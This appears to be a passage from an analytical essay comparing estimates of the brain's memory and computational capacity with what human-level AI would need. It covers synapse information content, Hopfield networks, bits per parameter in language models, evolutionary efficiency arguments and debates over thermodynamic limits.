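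Smith thinks Landauer's final figure is about ten times too low, and puts the total at 10^10 bits. Landauer measured how predictable English is by having people guess words, which does not show how confident they were in their guesses. Other researchers had people bet money on the next letter, and found that English carries about 1.3 bits per character, around seven times as much as Landauer's method implied.

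An earlier dispute concerned what the figure meant. L. Hunter's *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (1988) opens by calling the estimate "deeply flawed". Landauer (1988) replied with *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*. The distinction in that title matters here because a machine has to store whatever its abilities depend on, and recall tests may miss much of that. Merkle points out that Landauer did not measure skills such as riding a bicycle.

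Estimates based on people with exceptional memories vary too widely to settle the matter. Smith describes a group of mostly Polish Jews who memorised the Babylonian Talmud so exactly that they could name a given word on a given line. The text has 5,422 pages of about 2,800 characters each, which at 1.3 bits per character is only 2 × 10^7 bits. A much higher figure comes from a woman known as Elizabeth, who reportedly memorised a picture of a million random dots with one eye, then hours later combined it with a second picture, seen with the other eye, and saw a three-dimensional shape. If she could have done this every 15 minutes for 50 years, her memory would have held 10^13 bits. But the shapes were simple, such as a T, and Smith notes that she might have recognised them after memorising only 1 percent of the dots.

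Other attempts to count what people know also give small numbers. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* estimates that a person has to learn about 1.5 megabytes (about 10^7 bits) to use a language. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky guessed that a person needs 10 to 100 million "knowledge units" of a few hundred bits each, and put the total at a few hundred megabytes (quoted in Freitas and Merkle, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, 2004).

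### How many bits can a synapse hold?

Mahoney's 10^15 bits assumes one bit per synapse. Neuroscientists have since tried to measure how many bits a synapse actually holds. A synapse's strength is hard to record directly, but it closely follows the size of the spine, the small bulge on the receiving cell where many synapses sit. A synapse could hold several bits if the brain set spine sizes precisely enough to give it many distinguishable strengths, but very little if sizes varied at random.

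*Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) tests this precision by comparing pairs of synapses that one axon occasionally forms on the same branch of a cell. Both synapses receive the same signals and belong to the same cell, so they should have the same strength, and any difference between them shows how imprecisely the brain sets synaptic strength.

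The team used electron microscope images to reconstruct a block of rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories, measuring 6 by 6 by 5 thousandths of a millimetre. The block contained 287 complete spines. The team found ten suitable pairs in it and seven more in two other animals. The two spines in a pair were nearly the same size, typically varying by about 8 percent. The largest spine in the sample was 60 times the size of the smallest. The team calculated that about 26 sizes fit into this range if an ideal observer is to tell neighbouring sizes apart 69 percent of the time. Specifying one of 26 sizes takes log2(26), or 4.7 bits.

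Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same block with another method in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*. They sorted 288 spines into bins, each as wide as the typical variation within a pair, which they now put at 12 percent. The spines covered 24 bins. If every bin were equally common, a synapse would hold 4.59 bits, but some sizes are more common than others, which lowers the figure to 4.1. The two results agree closely, partly because they come from the same tissue. Ten to seventeen pairs from one part of the rat brain are also little evidence for a figure about all human synapses.

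At 4.7 bits each, 10^15 synapses could hold 4.7 × 10^15 bits. That makes the gap with Landauer's figure almost five times wider.

### Possible states and stored knowledge

These measurements count the states a synapse can be in. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* explains why this count is only an upper limit on memory capacity. An observer who could inspect every synapse directly could use all of those states to store information, but the brain has to retrieve information through the firing of its neurons. Its useful capacity is therefore what a network can both store and reliably retrieve.

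The Hopfield network, which John Hopfield described in 1982, shows how large the difference can be. In this simple model of memory, every unit is either on or off and connects to every other unit. To store a pattern, the network slightly strengthens the connection between any two units that are in the same state and weakens it between units in different states. Given part of a stored pattern, the units switch on and off until they settle into the whole pattern. If the network stores too many patterns, the changes to its connections interfere with one another and recall fails.

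This happens at roughly 0.15 patterns per unit. A network of 1,000 units can therefore store about 150 patterns of 1,000 bits each, or 150,000 bits. It has about a million connections, so each one contributes 0.15 bits, the figure Mahoney cites. (He also gives it as 0.3 bits per independent number, because the connection from A to B always has the same strength as the one from B to A.) Yet after 150 changes, each up or down by one, a connection can have any of 151 strengths, so recording its strength could take more than seven bits, about 50 times what it adds to the network's memory.

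Mahoney called the Hopfield network "a vast simplification of the brain", and more realistic models give different figures. In the basic model, synapse strengths can grow without limit. If each synapse has only a few possible strengths, new memories gradually overwrite old ones. But Barrett and van Rossum (2008) calculated in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* that such a network can still store about as much as one with unlimited strengths, provided each neuron has fewer than a certain number of synapses, which is comparable to the number found in real brains. According to *Population sparseness determines strength of Hebbian plasticity for maximal memory lifetime*, the settings that store the most patterns do not necessarily store the most information per synapse.

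Artificial networks allow a more direct comparison because researchers can control exactly what a network learns. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024) trained language models on invented biographies and counted how many facts the models could reproduce. After enough repetition, the models stored about two bits per parameter. In *How much do language models memorize?*, John Morris and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which a model can reproduce only by memorising, and found a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Computers commonly use 16 bits for each parameter during training, so artificial networks also store much less information than their number of possible states would suggest.

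At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, Landauer's 10^9 bits would fit in a language model with 300 to 500 million parameters, less than a millionth of the number of synapses Mahoney counts. This estimate covers only the storage of memorised facts, and a model of that size might not reason well about them.

### What could explain the gap?

Some of the gap comes from the choice of inputs. Byrnes thinks the brain has closer to 10^14 synapses than 10^15. At the Hopfield figure of 0.15 bits per synapse, that gives 1.5 × 10^13 bits. Smith's correction raises the recall figure to 10^10 bits. Together these changes reduce the ratio from a million to about 1,500, which still needs explaining.

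Mahoney suggested three causes. First, the brain may keep spare copies so that it still works when cells fail. Second, it learns to see, which Landauer's tests do not measure, and the visual cortex repeats the same basic filters many times, whereas a computer could reuse one copy. Third, the brain needs many on-off cells to produce a smooth result. For example, a muscle fibre either contracts or does not, so a smooth movement takes thousands of neurons that each control one fibre.

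Byrnes's more general explanation is that the brain may store many copies of the same knowledge. An ordinary computer can store a number once and fetch it from memory for each calculation. A synapse both stores a number and does the calculation, and no other part of the brain can use that number. If the brain uses one piece of knowledge in 1,000 different calculations, it may need 1,000 synapses to store it. This duplication would account for most of the remaining gap, but Byrnes offers it as a plausible guess and has no measurement of how often it occurs.

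Mahoney's own reading of the two figures is compatible with this. He explains that his figure of 10^9 bits for the brain's memory refers to its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest description that reproduces something. In his account, there would be 2^(10^9) brains distinguishable by their behaviour, and building one of them happens to take 10^15 synapses.

Another way to check the size of the gap is to estimate how much information a person could take in. A fast typist copying a manuscript makes about ten keystrokes per second, which is ten bits per second at about one bit per character. The biologist Peter Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate*, reports that Zheng and Meister found similar rates for speaking, reading and solving Rubik's cubes. Someone who absorbed ten bits per second, day and night for 100 years, would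 collect less than four gigabytes, or about 3 × 10^10 bits. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the synapses at about 50 terabytes, more than 10,000 times as much. This calculation assumes that people can't store information faster than they can act on it. But the senses take in about 10^9 bits per second, and the brain may learn from some of it without people being able to report it.

Cook also gives reasons to doubt that synapses hold long-term memories. In the hippocampus, most spines disappear and are replaced about every two weeks, yet memories can last for decades. Fruit fly larvae that learn to avoid a smell still avoid it as adults, although the relevant synapses break down during metamorphosis. His alternative, that neurons store memories through the way they read their genes, is speculative. If something like it were true, counting synapses would be a poor way to estimate the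 brain's memory. The recall tests would be unaffected, because they measure what people remember regardless of where the brain stores it.

### Would the brain's knowledge fit on a graphics card?

Byrnes uses language models to estimate the brain's knowledge in another way. He asks what it would take to run an AI system on a gaming computer with an RTX 4090, a graphics card that Nvidia introduced in 2022. The system he has in mind would have to do more than ordinary paid work. It would be as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, and researchers would have had a few years to make it efficient. His estimate of its memory goes as follows:

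1. About a tenth of the cortex mainly stores things that language models also know, such as grammar, vocabulary and facts about celebrities and insects.
2. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Byrnes guesses that engineers could compress it to 100 gigabytes without losing much.
3. He guesses that GPT-3 knows 100 times as much about these subjects as any person does. A person's share is then about one gigabyte.
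4. If the rest of the cortex stores information at the same density, the whole cortex holds about ten gigabytes, or roughly 10^11 bits.

Ten gigabytes spread over 10^14 synapses is about a thousandth of a bit per synapse. Byrnes also notes that a person would collect ten gigabytes by permanently storing 100 bits every second for 25 years. He thinks that rate is, if anything, too high, and it is 50 times Landauer's. The 100 gigabytes in step 2 also looks reasonable, since GPT-3 could hold 44 to 79 gigabytes at 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter.

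Steps 1 and 3 are much weaker. One reader objected that the argument is circular because it assumes that a 2022 language model already contained everything a person needs to know to use language. Byrnes replied that people outperform such models because they learn and reason differently, and that he could not think what hundreds of gigabytes of extra knowledge would consist of. He also believed engineers could compress existing models for recognising speech, producing speech, interpreting images or controlling robots to under a gigabyte each.

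| Estimate | Bits | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* | 10^7 | What a person learns in order to use a language |
| Landauer | 10^9 | What people remember in tests, over a lifetime |
| Smith | 10^10 | Landauer's figure with a better measure of how predictable English is |
| Zheng and Meister | 3 × 10^10 | Ten bits per second for 100 years |
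| Byrnes | 10^11 | Knowledge in the cortex, scaled from GPT-3 |
| Hopfield network | 1.5 × 10^14 | Retrievable patterns, at 0.15 bits for each of 10^15 synapses |
| Mahoney | 10^15 | One bit for each of 10^15 synapses |
| Bartol and colleagues | 4.7 × 10^15 | Distinguishable sizes of 10^15 synapses |

Ten gigabytes would fit in the graphics card's 24 gigabytes of memory. The card can read about 1,000 gigabytes per second, so it could read all of the system's stored knowledge 100 times per second. Byrnes thinks this is very likely fast enough, especially since people seem to use only a small part of their knowledge at a time. For example, someone may not notice that a painting resembles a drawing they once made until a friend reminds them of the drawing, which suggests that the brain does not search all its memories for every thought. Byrnes also argues that a computing speed of 10^14 FLOP/s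 would be more than enough, and the card performs about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

Byrnes later considered raising the estimate from ten gigabytes to 100 and said this hardly affected his view. But 100 gigabytes is four times the card's memory, and reading that much data would take a tenth of a second.

### Storing less can mean calculating more

Jacob Cannell, who has written his own estimates of the hardware AI needs, agrees that the brain probably stores far less than 10^14 bytes of information. But he denies that this makes the brain's network any easier to run. He thinks a network that runs efficiently never stores its information compactly.

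One of Cannell's examples is software that draws three-dimensional scenes. A small neural network can store a whole scene in its parameters, but the computer has to use all of them to calculate the colour of a single point. A program can instead store the scene in a large lookup table, which takes up much more space, but the program reads only a few entries for each point. Cannell thinks the brain resembles the table. It has a huge number of synapses and uses few of them at any moment, while a language model has fewer parameters and uses all of them for every word.

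If he is right, a machine must either store something close to the brain's full network or do more calculation to make up for a smaller one. Running the full network on graphics cards would be slow for two reasons:

- The cards reach their top speed only on tables of numbers with few gaps. Brain connections are sparse, so a table that covers them all would have about 10^15 entries, mostly zeros. Updating it 100 times per second takes 10^17 operations per second, a thousand times Byrnes's figure.
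- A card normally saves time by fetching a weight once and using it for many inputs. A single brain has only one set of inputs at any moment, so the card would have to fetch about one byte for every operation. At 10^14 operations per second that is 10^14 bytes per second, the combined memory speed of 100 RTX 4090s.

Cannell has suggested that training a human-level system would take about 1,000 graphics processors, with memory as the limit. Another reader of Byrnes's post, a computer engineer, also saw memory as the main constraint. He assumed 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 1,000 updates per second, and calculated that 17 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips could do the arithmetic at their top speed. But at one byte each, the weights would take up 68 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 850 H100s.

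Byrnes tested Cannell's idea by comparing how much computation the brain and GPT-3 use. If the brain uses more synapses to reduce the number of operations, it should do more thinking per operation than GPT-3 does. Byrnes estimates that one forward and backward pass through GPT-3 takes about 3 × 10^11 operations. A tenth of the cortex, working for the 0.3 seconds he allows for a thought, would use 10^14 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 3 × 10^12 operations. On these numbers GPT-3 uses a tenth as many operations as the brain, which is the opposite of what Cannell's idea predicts.

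The comparison works only if a pass through GPT-3, which processes about one word, achieves as much as 0.3 seconds of human thought. Cannell does not accept this comparison, and notes that the brain also learns from far less data. Byrnes's estimate of stored knowledge is consistent with the recall tests, which is some reason to think a machine could manage with much less than 10^15 bits. It does not show that ten gigabytes would be enough, because nobody has built the program that would use them.

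### Getting at the memory

Mahoney's 2009 design for a brain-sized network shows how much a machine can lose by keeping its memory and processors separate. The Jaguar supercomputer had 299 terabytes of memory and 10,000 terabytes of disk. The network's weights alone would fit in memory, but its 4,000-terabyte list of connections would fit only on disk.

Even with enough memory, a processor would take far too long to go through the list. Memory chips are fastest when a program reads one location after another, but this program would keep jumping between scattered locations, as Porter had warned. Mahoney allowed 50 billionths of a second for each jump, half as long as Porter had. At that rate, reaching 10^15 connections takes 5 × 10^7 seconds, which Mahoney rounded up to 10^8, or about three years. The brain does the same work in tens of milliseconds, so the computer would be about a billion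 times too slow. A faster multiplier would make no difference, because the processor would spend nearly all its time waiting for data.

Mahoney's division of the brain among a million processors avoids most of the jumps, because each processor works through its own full table in order. This adds work on empty cells, which raised his estimate to between 10^17 and 10^18 operations per second. Each processor also has to read its whole 1.25-gigabyte table for every update, so 10 to 100 updates per second require reading 12.5 to 125 gigabytes per second. Much less data passes between the processors. Mahoney assumed that a million nerve fibres run in and out of each cubic millimetre, each carrying 10 to 100 bits per second, for a total of at most 12.5 megabytes per second. The design therefore works only if most connections are short, as they are in the brain. He thought a few hundred Jaguar supercomputers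 could run it.

AI Impacts compared brains and supercomputers using traversed edges per second (TEPS), the number of connections a machine can follow each second. The standard test involves almost no arithmetic, so the score mainly measures how fast the machine can find and move data.

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimates that the brain performs between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. The fastest computer in November 2014, Sequoia at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reached 2.3 × 10^13, near the bottom of that range. At the prices of the time, renting enough machines to match the brain would have cost between $4,700 and $170,000 per hour.

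The test networks have about 32 connections per point, while a neuron has thousands. Their connections are also random, which makes them harder to follow than the brain's mostly local ones. AI Impacts expects these differences from the brain to matter little. It is less sure that following one connection is equivalent to one spike, since the exact timing of a spike may carry extra information. Its range is a minimum for a computer that simulates the brain's neurons and their connections. Byrnes expects a program to store the same knowledge in a more compact form, which would leave fewer connections to follow.

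## Would evolution have found a cheaper way to think?

Brains are expensive organs. If a much cheaper way to think existed, natural selection should have favoured the animals that used it. The large, energy-hungry human brain therefore looks like evidence that no algorithmic shortcut exists. Step by step, the argument is:

1. Brain tissue costs an animal a lot to grow and run.
2. Natural selection tends to remove costs that bring no matching benefit.
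3. If a much cheaper way to do the same thinking had been within evolution's reach, animals that used it would have left more offspring, and the method would have spread.
4. Human brains are still very costly, so no such method was within reach.
5. Engineers are unlikely to find a method that evolution could not reach.

Steps 1 to 4 are about animals. Step 5 extends the conclusion to computers, and nothing in the first four steps supports it.

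Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made a more cautious version of the argument in a 2020 draft report, which Byrnes quotes in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*. She was writing about transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, rather than human-level AI. She thought it quite unlikely that such a system could run on only 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times less than Carlsmith's 10^15 for the brain. The system's design would have to be much more efficient than the one natural selection produced, and she wrote, "I don't think we have strong reason to expect this on priors," meaning before looking at more specific evidence.

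### What a brain costs

The brain makes up about 2 percent of body weight and uses around 20 percent of the body's energy at rest. Bones make up about 15 percent of body weight and use only 5 percent of that energy. The brain's energy use hardly falls during sleep, and at 20 watts it uses roughly 400 kilocalories a day. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* puts the brain's share of energy use at 65 percent in newborns, and reports that communication takes four fifths of the energy used in the human cortex.

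Large brains have other drawbacks. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, which makes human births unusually difficult. Most of the brain's growth happens after birth, during a long childhood in which other people have to provide the food. Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues (2014) estimated that the brain's share of the body's resting energy use peaks around age five, at about two thirds, which is later than the newborn figure suggests. Children's bodies grow most slowly at about the same age, which suggests that the brain's energy use delays the rest of their growth. According to The Conversation, the benefits of serious thinking don't outweigh the drawbacks for most animals.

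If the brain's energy use fell in proportion to the computation it does, halving that computation would free 10 percent of the body's resting energy. Cutting it to a tenth would free 18 percent, and cutting it to a thousandth would free almost 20 percent, so nearly all of the benefit comes from the first factor of ten. These savings would be a very large advantage for an animal that is often short of food, so selection would strongly favour a method of thinking that needs less computation.

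Natural selection sometimes removes nerve tissue that uses a lot of energy. Damian Moran and colleagues (2015) studied a Mexican fish that has sighted populations in rivers and blind ones in caves. They estimated that the eyes and the brain tissue used for vision consume about 15 percent of a small sighted fish's resting energy. In the caves, where there is no light and little food, the fish have lost their eyes.

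A more efficient way to think would not necessarily have produced smaller brains, however, because an animal might benefit from having more brain tissue if each gram achieved more. Brain size alone is therefore weak evidence about whether evolution found a very efficient method. The argument depends on the claim that a more efficient method would have spread through natural selection, whatever happened to brain size afterwards.

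The argument also applies more strongly to Mahoney's 10^16 operations per second than to his 10^15 bits. Sending signals uses a lot of energy, so selection strongly favors brains that send fewer. A rarely active synapse uses less energy, although the cell still has to build and maintain it. If the brain stores the same knowledge in many places, as Byrnes suggests, the extra copies may have survived selection because they use little energy.

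### Do some animals think more cheaply?

If evolution could have produced a way of thinking that needs less computation, some species might have evolved it. That species would match another's abilities with far fewer neurons or far less energy.

Differences in brain size are poor evidence that evolution found a more efficient way to think. A cow's brain is more than 100 times the size of a mouse's, but the cow is no smarter, according to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*. Larger bodies may need more brain tissue for routine work that has little to do with intelligence. This suggests that a machine without a body could leave out part of what the brain does.

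Counting neurons gives a better comparison. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel developed a way to do this by breaking brain tissue down into a uniform liquid and counting the cell nuclei in samples of it. She found that rodent species with more neurons also have larger neurons, while primate neurons stay about the same size. A rodent brain with as many neurons as a human brain would weigh about 35 kilograms. She also estimated that a neuron uses about the same amount of energy in all the rodent and primate species she compared. Primates therefore fit more neurons into the same space, but each neuron uses about as much energy as a rodent's.

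Her counts also show that the total number of neurons can be misleading. An African elephant has about 257 billion, three times as many as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. Its cortex has about 5.6 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in the human cortex. Most of the elephant's extra neurons probably do something other than thinking, so the elephant isn't evidence for or against a shortcut.

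Primate brains may also save energy by making fewer connections. In 2021, Argonne National Laboratory reported that primate neurons have two to five times fewer synapses than mouse neurons. To find out why, the researchers trained artificial neural networks while penalizing them for sending signals and for building and maintaining synapses, both of which use energy in real brains. The results suggested that energy use is one reason for the sparser wiring. This supports the claim that selection removes waste, and it suggests that Mahoney's count is somewhat high, because his figure of 8,000 synapses per neuron came from mouse cortex. But the saving is only a factor of a few, and the human brain already has it.

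Crows and parrots solve many of the same problems as monkeys and apes, with brains the size of a walnut or smaller. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues (2016) counted neurons in 28 bird species and found that parrots and songbirds have, on average, about twice as many as primates with brains of the same weight. In the forebrain, which includes the birds' counterpart of the cortex, large parrots and crows have as many neurons as some monkeys with much bigger brains. So these birds, too, are clever for their brain size mainly because their neurons are small and packed close together.

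Bird neurons may also use less energy than mammal neurons. Kaya von Eugen and colleagues (2022) measured how much glucose the brains of awake pigeons use, and calculated that a pigeon neuron needs about a third as much as a typical mammal neuron. Living cells can evidently do the job with less energy, yet mammals have not evolved neurons like these, which is evidence against the idea that selection always finds the most efficient option. The difference is only a factor of three, though, and it comes from more efficient neurons. Nobody has shown that birds use a different method of thinking.

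Some extinct human relatives had brains roughly a third the size of ours. *Homo floresiensis*, from the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain of about 420 cubic centimetres, and *Homo naledi*, from South Africa, had one of about 460 to 610. Archaeologists found stone tools alongside *Homo floresiensis*, and some researchers claim that *Homo naledi* buried its dead, though others dispute this. But making simple stone tools and burying the dead are much less demanding than the work people are now paid for, so we can't conclude from these species that a smaller brain could do that work. If one could, the estimate of the computing power needed would again fall by about a factor of three.

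People with larger brains do slightly better on intelligence tests. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues (2015) combined 88 studies covering more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Gideon Nave and colleagues (2019) found a correlation of 0.19 in a single sample of about 13,600 people. By these estimates, brain volume accounts for only about 4 to 6 percent of the variation in scores.

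Most of the variation in test scores must come from something other than brain size, and some of it probably comes from how well the brain is wired. If so, an ordinary brain could do more with the same hardware, which is the best sign in these comparisons that biology could reach a better method. We can't easily estimate how much computation that method would save, because test scores don't convert into operations per second. Healthy adult brains also rarely differ in size by more than a factor of two, so these studies can't show whether a brain a tenth of the size could do as well.

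### What was within reach?

No known animal matches human thinking with a tenth of the neurons. We would expect this if no more efficient method existed, but also if one existed that evolution could not reach.

Evolution might have been unable to reach a good method for several reasons. Selection works through small changes, and each one has to help the animal that carries it, or at least do little harm. A method that only works once ten new parts are in place has almost no chance of appearing. Neurons are also slow, so an animal cannot rely on a calculation that takes thousands of steps in a row, even if it takes fewer steps in total than other methods.

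Selection has also had little time to adapt the brain to the work that human-level AI is supposed to do. Writing is about 5,000 years old, or around 200 generations, and computer programming began within living memory. But people learn these skills with a cortex that mammals have had for about 200 million years. If the cortex learns by one general method, selection has had plenty of time to improve it.

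Cotra tried to judge what engineers can do by looking at other technologies. Christiano had briefly compared human inventions with their natural counterparts and found that the inventions typically took 10 to 1,000 times more energy to run and 1,000 to 100,000 times more to make. If AI follows the same pattern, a machine would need more computation than the brain, and Cotra's central guess for training was 1,000 times more.

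Byrnes objects that this counts the same inefficiency twice, because Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s is already a figure for computers. At an efficiency that Byrnes took from existing hardware, and later said might be too generous, a machine doing that much computation would use 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times as much power as the brain. The estimate therefore already makes the machine far less energy-efficient than the brain. Multiplying by another 1,000 would give 200 megawatts.

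He expects the correction to go the other way, because a programmer who understands what a group of neurons does can skip the neurons. For example, animals have small circuits that produce rhythms by cycling activity around a loop. Simulating a loop of 30 neurons requires tracking every cell and connection, but a program can produce the same rhythm with one line of code that calculates a sine wave.

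Byrnes's argument assumes that the brain learns by a method very different from today's neural networks, and that people can understand this method but have not yet discovered it. He says he doesn't fully believe these assumptions. The sine wave is also an unusually easy case, because a rhythm has a short formula and there may be none for recognising a face or following an argument. His objection to double-counting does not depend on these assumptions, and it removes much of the support that Cotra's technology comparison gave to the evolution argument.

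### Is the brain close to the physical limits?

Jacob Cannell tries to support the evolution argument with physics. He argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain's energy use is within about a factor of ten of the minimum for a conventional computer of its size. If he is right, selection has already made the brain's hardware about as good as it can be.

Cannell starts from the Landauer limit, which at room temperature is about 0.02 electronvolts for each bit erased. (One electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules.) According to Cannell, a switch that used this little energy would be wrong about half the time. He calculates an error rate of 1 percent at 0.1 electronvolts, and says that really reliable switching takes about 1. He then estimates the two main things the brain spends energy on:

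- **Wiring.** The brain has about 10^9 metres of axons and dendrites, each carrying about ten bits per second. Moving a bit reliably takes about one electronvolt for every nanometre, which adds up to about 1 watt.
- **Synapses.** Cannell treats each use of a synapse as a multiplication with about eight bits of precision. A device that represents numbers by the size of a signal needs about 100,000 charged particles to be that precise, and at 0.1 electronvolts each they use about 10^-15 joules. With 10^14 to 10^15 multiplications per second, that is 0.1 to 1 watt.

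Together these come to between 1 and 2 watts. Cannell says the brain uses about 10 watts for computing, so there is not much energy left to save.

The most detailed reply, DaemonicSigil's *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, challenges each part of the estimate. A computer may need one electronvolt to hold a bit reliably, but it can in principle recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. An ideal digital device, which doesn't rely on signals of varying size, could multiply two eight-bit numbers using about 0.3 electronvolts, whereas Cannell's method takes thousands. Moving information also has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

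Cannell answered that these savings require reversible computing, in which a machine avoids erasing information and so avoids the heat that erasing produces. Nobody knows how to build a practical reversible computer, and hardly anyone is working on one. He also objected that the reply had ignored the wiring inside a digital multiplier, which by his estimate needs about 100,000 segments of wire. He agreed that he should narrow his claim to "limits for conventional computation". Physics does not forbid a much more efficient computer, so his case rests on engineers not knowing how to build one.

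Another objection is consistent with this restriction. In the discussion under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, a commenter pointed out that a synapse releases about 10,000 molecules to pass on one spike and then has to collect them again. The cell also has to pump back thousands of charged particles that flow through its membrane. The commenter could not see how such a process could be even within a factor of 1,000 of the limit. Cannell replied that a synapse also stores a weight, multiplies by it and adjusts it, and that learning requires a weight precise enough to add up many small, noisy changes. The commenter was not convinced that this explained the need for so many molecules.

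The answer depends heavily on how precise a synapse has to be, which nobody has settled. In Cannell's formula, each extra bit of precision requires four times as many charged particles. Eight bits require about 65,000, which he rounds up to 100,000. At the 4.7 bits that Bartol's team measured in rat synapses, the same formula gives fewer than 700. The minimum energy for synapses would then be about a hundred times lower than Cannell's figure, and the brain would look much less energy-efficient. However, he expects the most precise synapses to use most of the energy, so a calculation based on average precision may understate the energy needed.

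Even if Cannell is right about the hardware, we can't use the Landauer limit to judge whether the brain uses a good algorithm. The limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, and it doesn't determine how many bits a machine must erase to do a task. For example, a machine with perfect hardware could add up the whole numbers from 1 to a million one at a time, using the least energy that physics allows for each of its 999,999 additions. It would still waste nearly all of that energy, because another machine could get the same answer in two steps by multiplying 1,000,000 by 1,000,001 and halving the result.

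Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* only partly addresses how much of the brain's computation thinking requires. He describes his case about software as softer and less quantitative than his case about hardware. A critic in the discussion under *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* said that, on software, Cannell points out that human vision takes close to the fewest possible sequential steps, then turns to current deep-learning systems, and never covers reasoning in general. In the discussion of the prize, Cannell also argued that the process that optimised the brain's hardware optimised its wiring and learning methods over the same period. This restates the evolution argument, so it adds no independent support. Synapses are also easier to improve than methods of reasoning, because every animal with a nervous system uses them and a small change in one can save a little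 energy straight away.

### Efficient at what?

Animals and engineers have different reasons to save energy. A person has to find food for a 20-watt brain. A machine that used 1,000 times as much power would need 20 kilowatts, which costs about $2 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. That is well below the minimum wage in most rich countries. Energy would matter more if people wanted very many of these machines. Cannell calculates that the world's power output, which he puts at under 5 trillion watts, could run only about 250 million of them.

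Engineers have so far built machines that are much less energy-efficient than the brains evolution produced. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, write that brains learn and adapt over a lifetime using orders of magnitude less energy than modern AI systems. But this doesn't show that brains need less computation, because a machine can use more energy than a brain while performing fewer operations if each operation takes more energy.

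Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) that the brain's efficiency is almost no evidence of how hard it will be to build transformative AI. He says evolution usually produces complicated, efficient designs, even where a simple, inefficient one would serve human purposes almost as well or better. Birds, for example, fly a long way on little food, with wings that are very hard to copy. Aeroplanes burn far more energy, but fuel is cheap, and they carry more and fly faster. He argues that the brain would likewise look just as intricate and efficient even if transformative AI required only a simple neural network ten times the brain's size.

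Kokotajlo's argument is a good answer to anyone who says that AI must be far off because the brain is so refined. But it doesn't support the idea that AI could need less computing power than the brain, since his simple design is bigger than the brain. His argument is consistent with human-level AI needing at least 10^16 operations per second.

His point that brains and machines serve different purposes does bear on whether there is a shortcut. Selection favoured brains that kept a whole animal alive, which meant controlling muscles, regulating the body, finding food and mates, and recovering from injury. A machine that only does office work can leave out most of these functions. The evolution argument doesn't rule out that saving, because an animal that left them out would have died.

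### How large a saving can the argument exclude?

The argument is strongest for designs that resemble the brain, with huge numbers of simple units working at the same time and learning by small changes to their connections. For these designs, it makes a saving of more than about tenfold unlikely, but it cannot exclude smaller ones. Bird neurons use a third as much energy as mammal neurons, and primate neurons have between a half and a fifth as many synapses as mouse neurons, so selection has left differences of this size between species. A tenfold saving would have freed 18 percent of the body's resting energy, and it is hard to believe that selection failed to produce it in mammals over millions of years if a series of small, useful steps led there.

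It is difficult to turn this into a minimum number of operations per second, because the minimum depends on how much computation the brain does. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain-like machine probably needs at least 10^14. But Carlsmith's main range for the brain is 10^13 to 10^17, which puts the minimum anywhere from 10^12 to 10^16. The system Cotra doubted, at 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s, is at or below the bottom of this range, so her doubt is reasonable for brain-like designs.

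The argument sets a much weaker lower limit on memory, because spare copies of the same knowledge take up relatively few of the brain's resources. It sets no limit for programs that work through thousands of steps in a row or reuse one stored number in a thousand calculations, because neurons could never have run them.

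## Which savings can a computer make that a brain cannot?

A computer can use one stored number in many places, which synapses can't do. This can save a lot of memory in early vision, where the brain repeats the same filters. Mahoney noted in his April 2008 message that a machine could store one small filter and scan it across the image.

A filter of this kind is a small grid of weights. To apply it, the brain or the computer multiplies the brightness of each point in a patch of the image by the matching weight and adds up the results. A high total might mean that the patch contains a bright spot. Suppose the filter has 100 weights and has to cover a million positions. Neurons need a separate set of synapses for each position, while a computer needs only one set:

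**brain: 10^6 positions × 100 weights = 10^8 stored weights**

**computer: 100 stored weights**

**both: 10^6 positions × 100 weights = 10^8 operations per image**

Sharing the weights cuts the memory by a factor of a million but doesn't reduce the number of operations. At ten images per second, both the brain and the computer perform 10^9 operations per second, which is also Moravec's figure for the retina.

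A real machine saves somewhat less memory than this. A computer engineer commenting on Byrnes's post pointed out that many processing units have to work on the image at once to process it fast enough, and each needs its own copy of the filter. But 10,000 units with 100 weights each would hold only 10^6 weights, a hundredth of what the neurons need.

### Can neurons share weights?

A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position in its input. *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018) explains that neurons could do this only if many of them kept exactly the same weights, and that there is no evidence that they do. A synapse changes in response to nearby activity, so it cannot match itself to a synapse elsewhere. *Score Broadcast and Decorrelation* (2026) still reports no known mechanism for carrying weights from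 one place to another.

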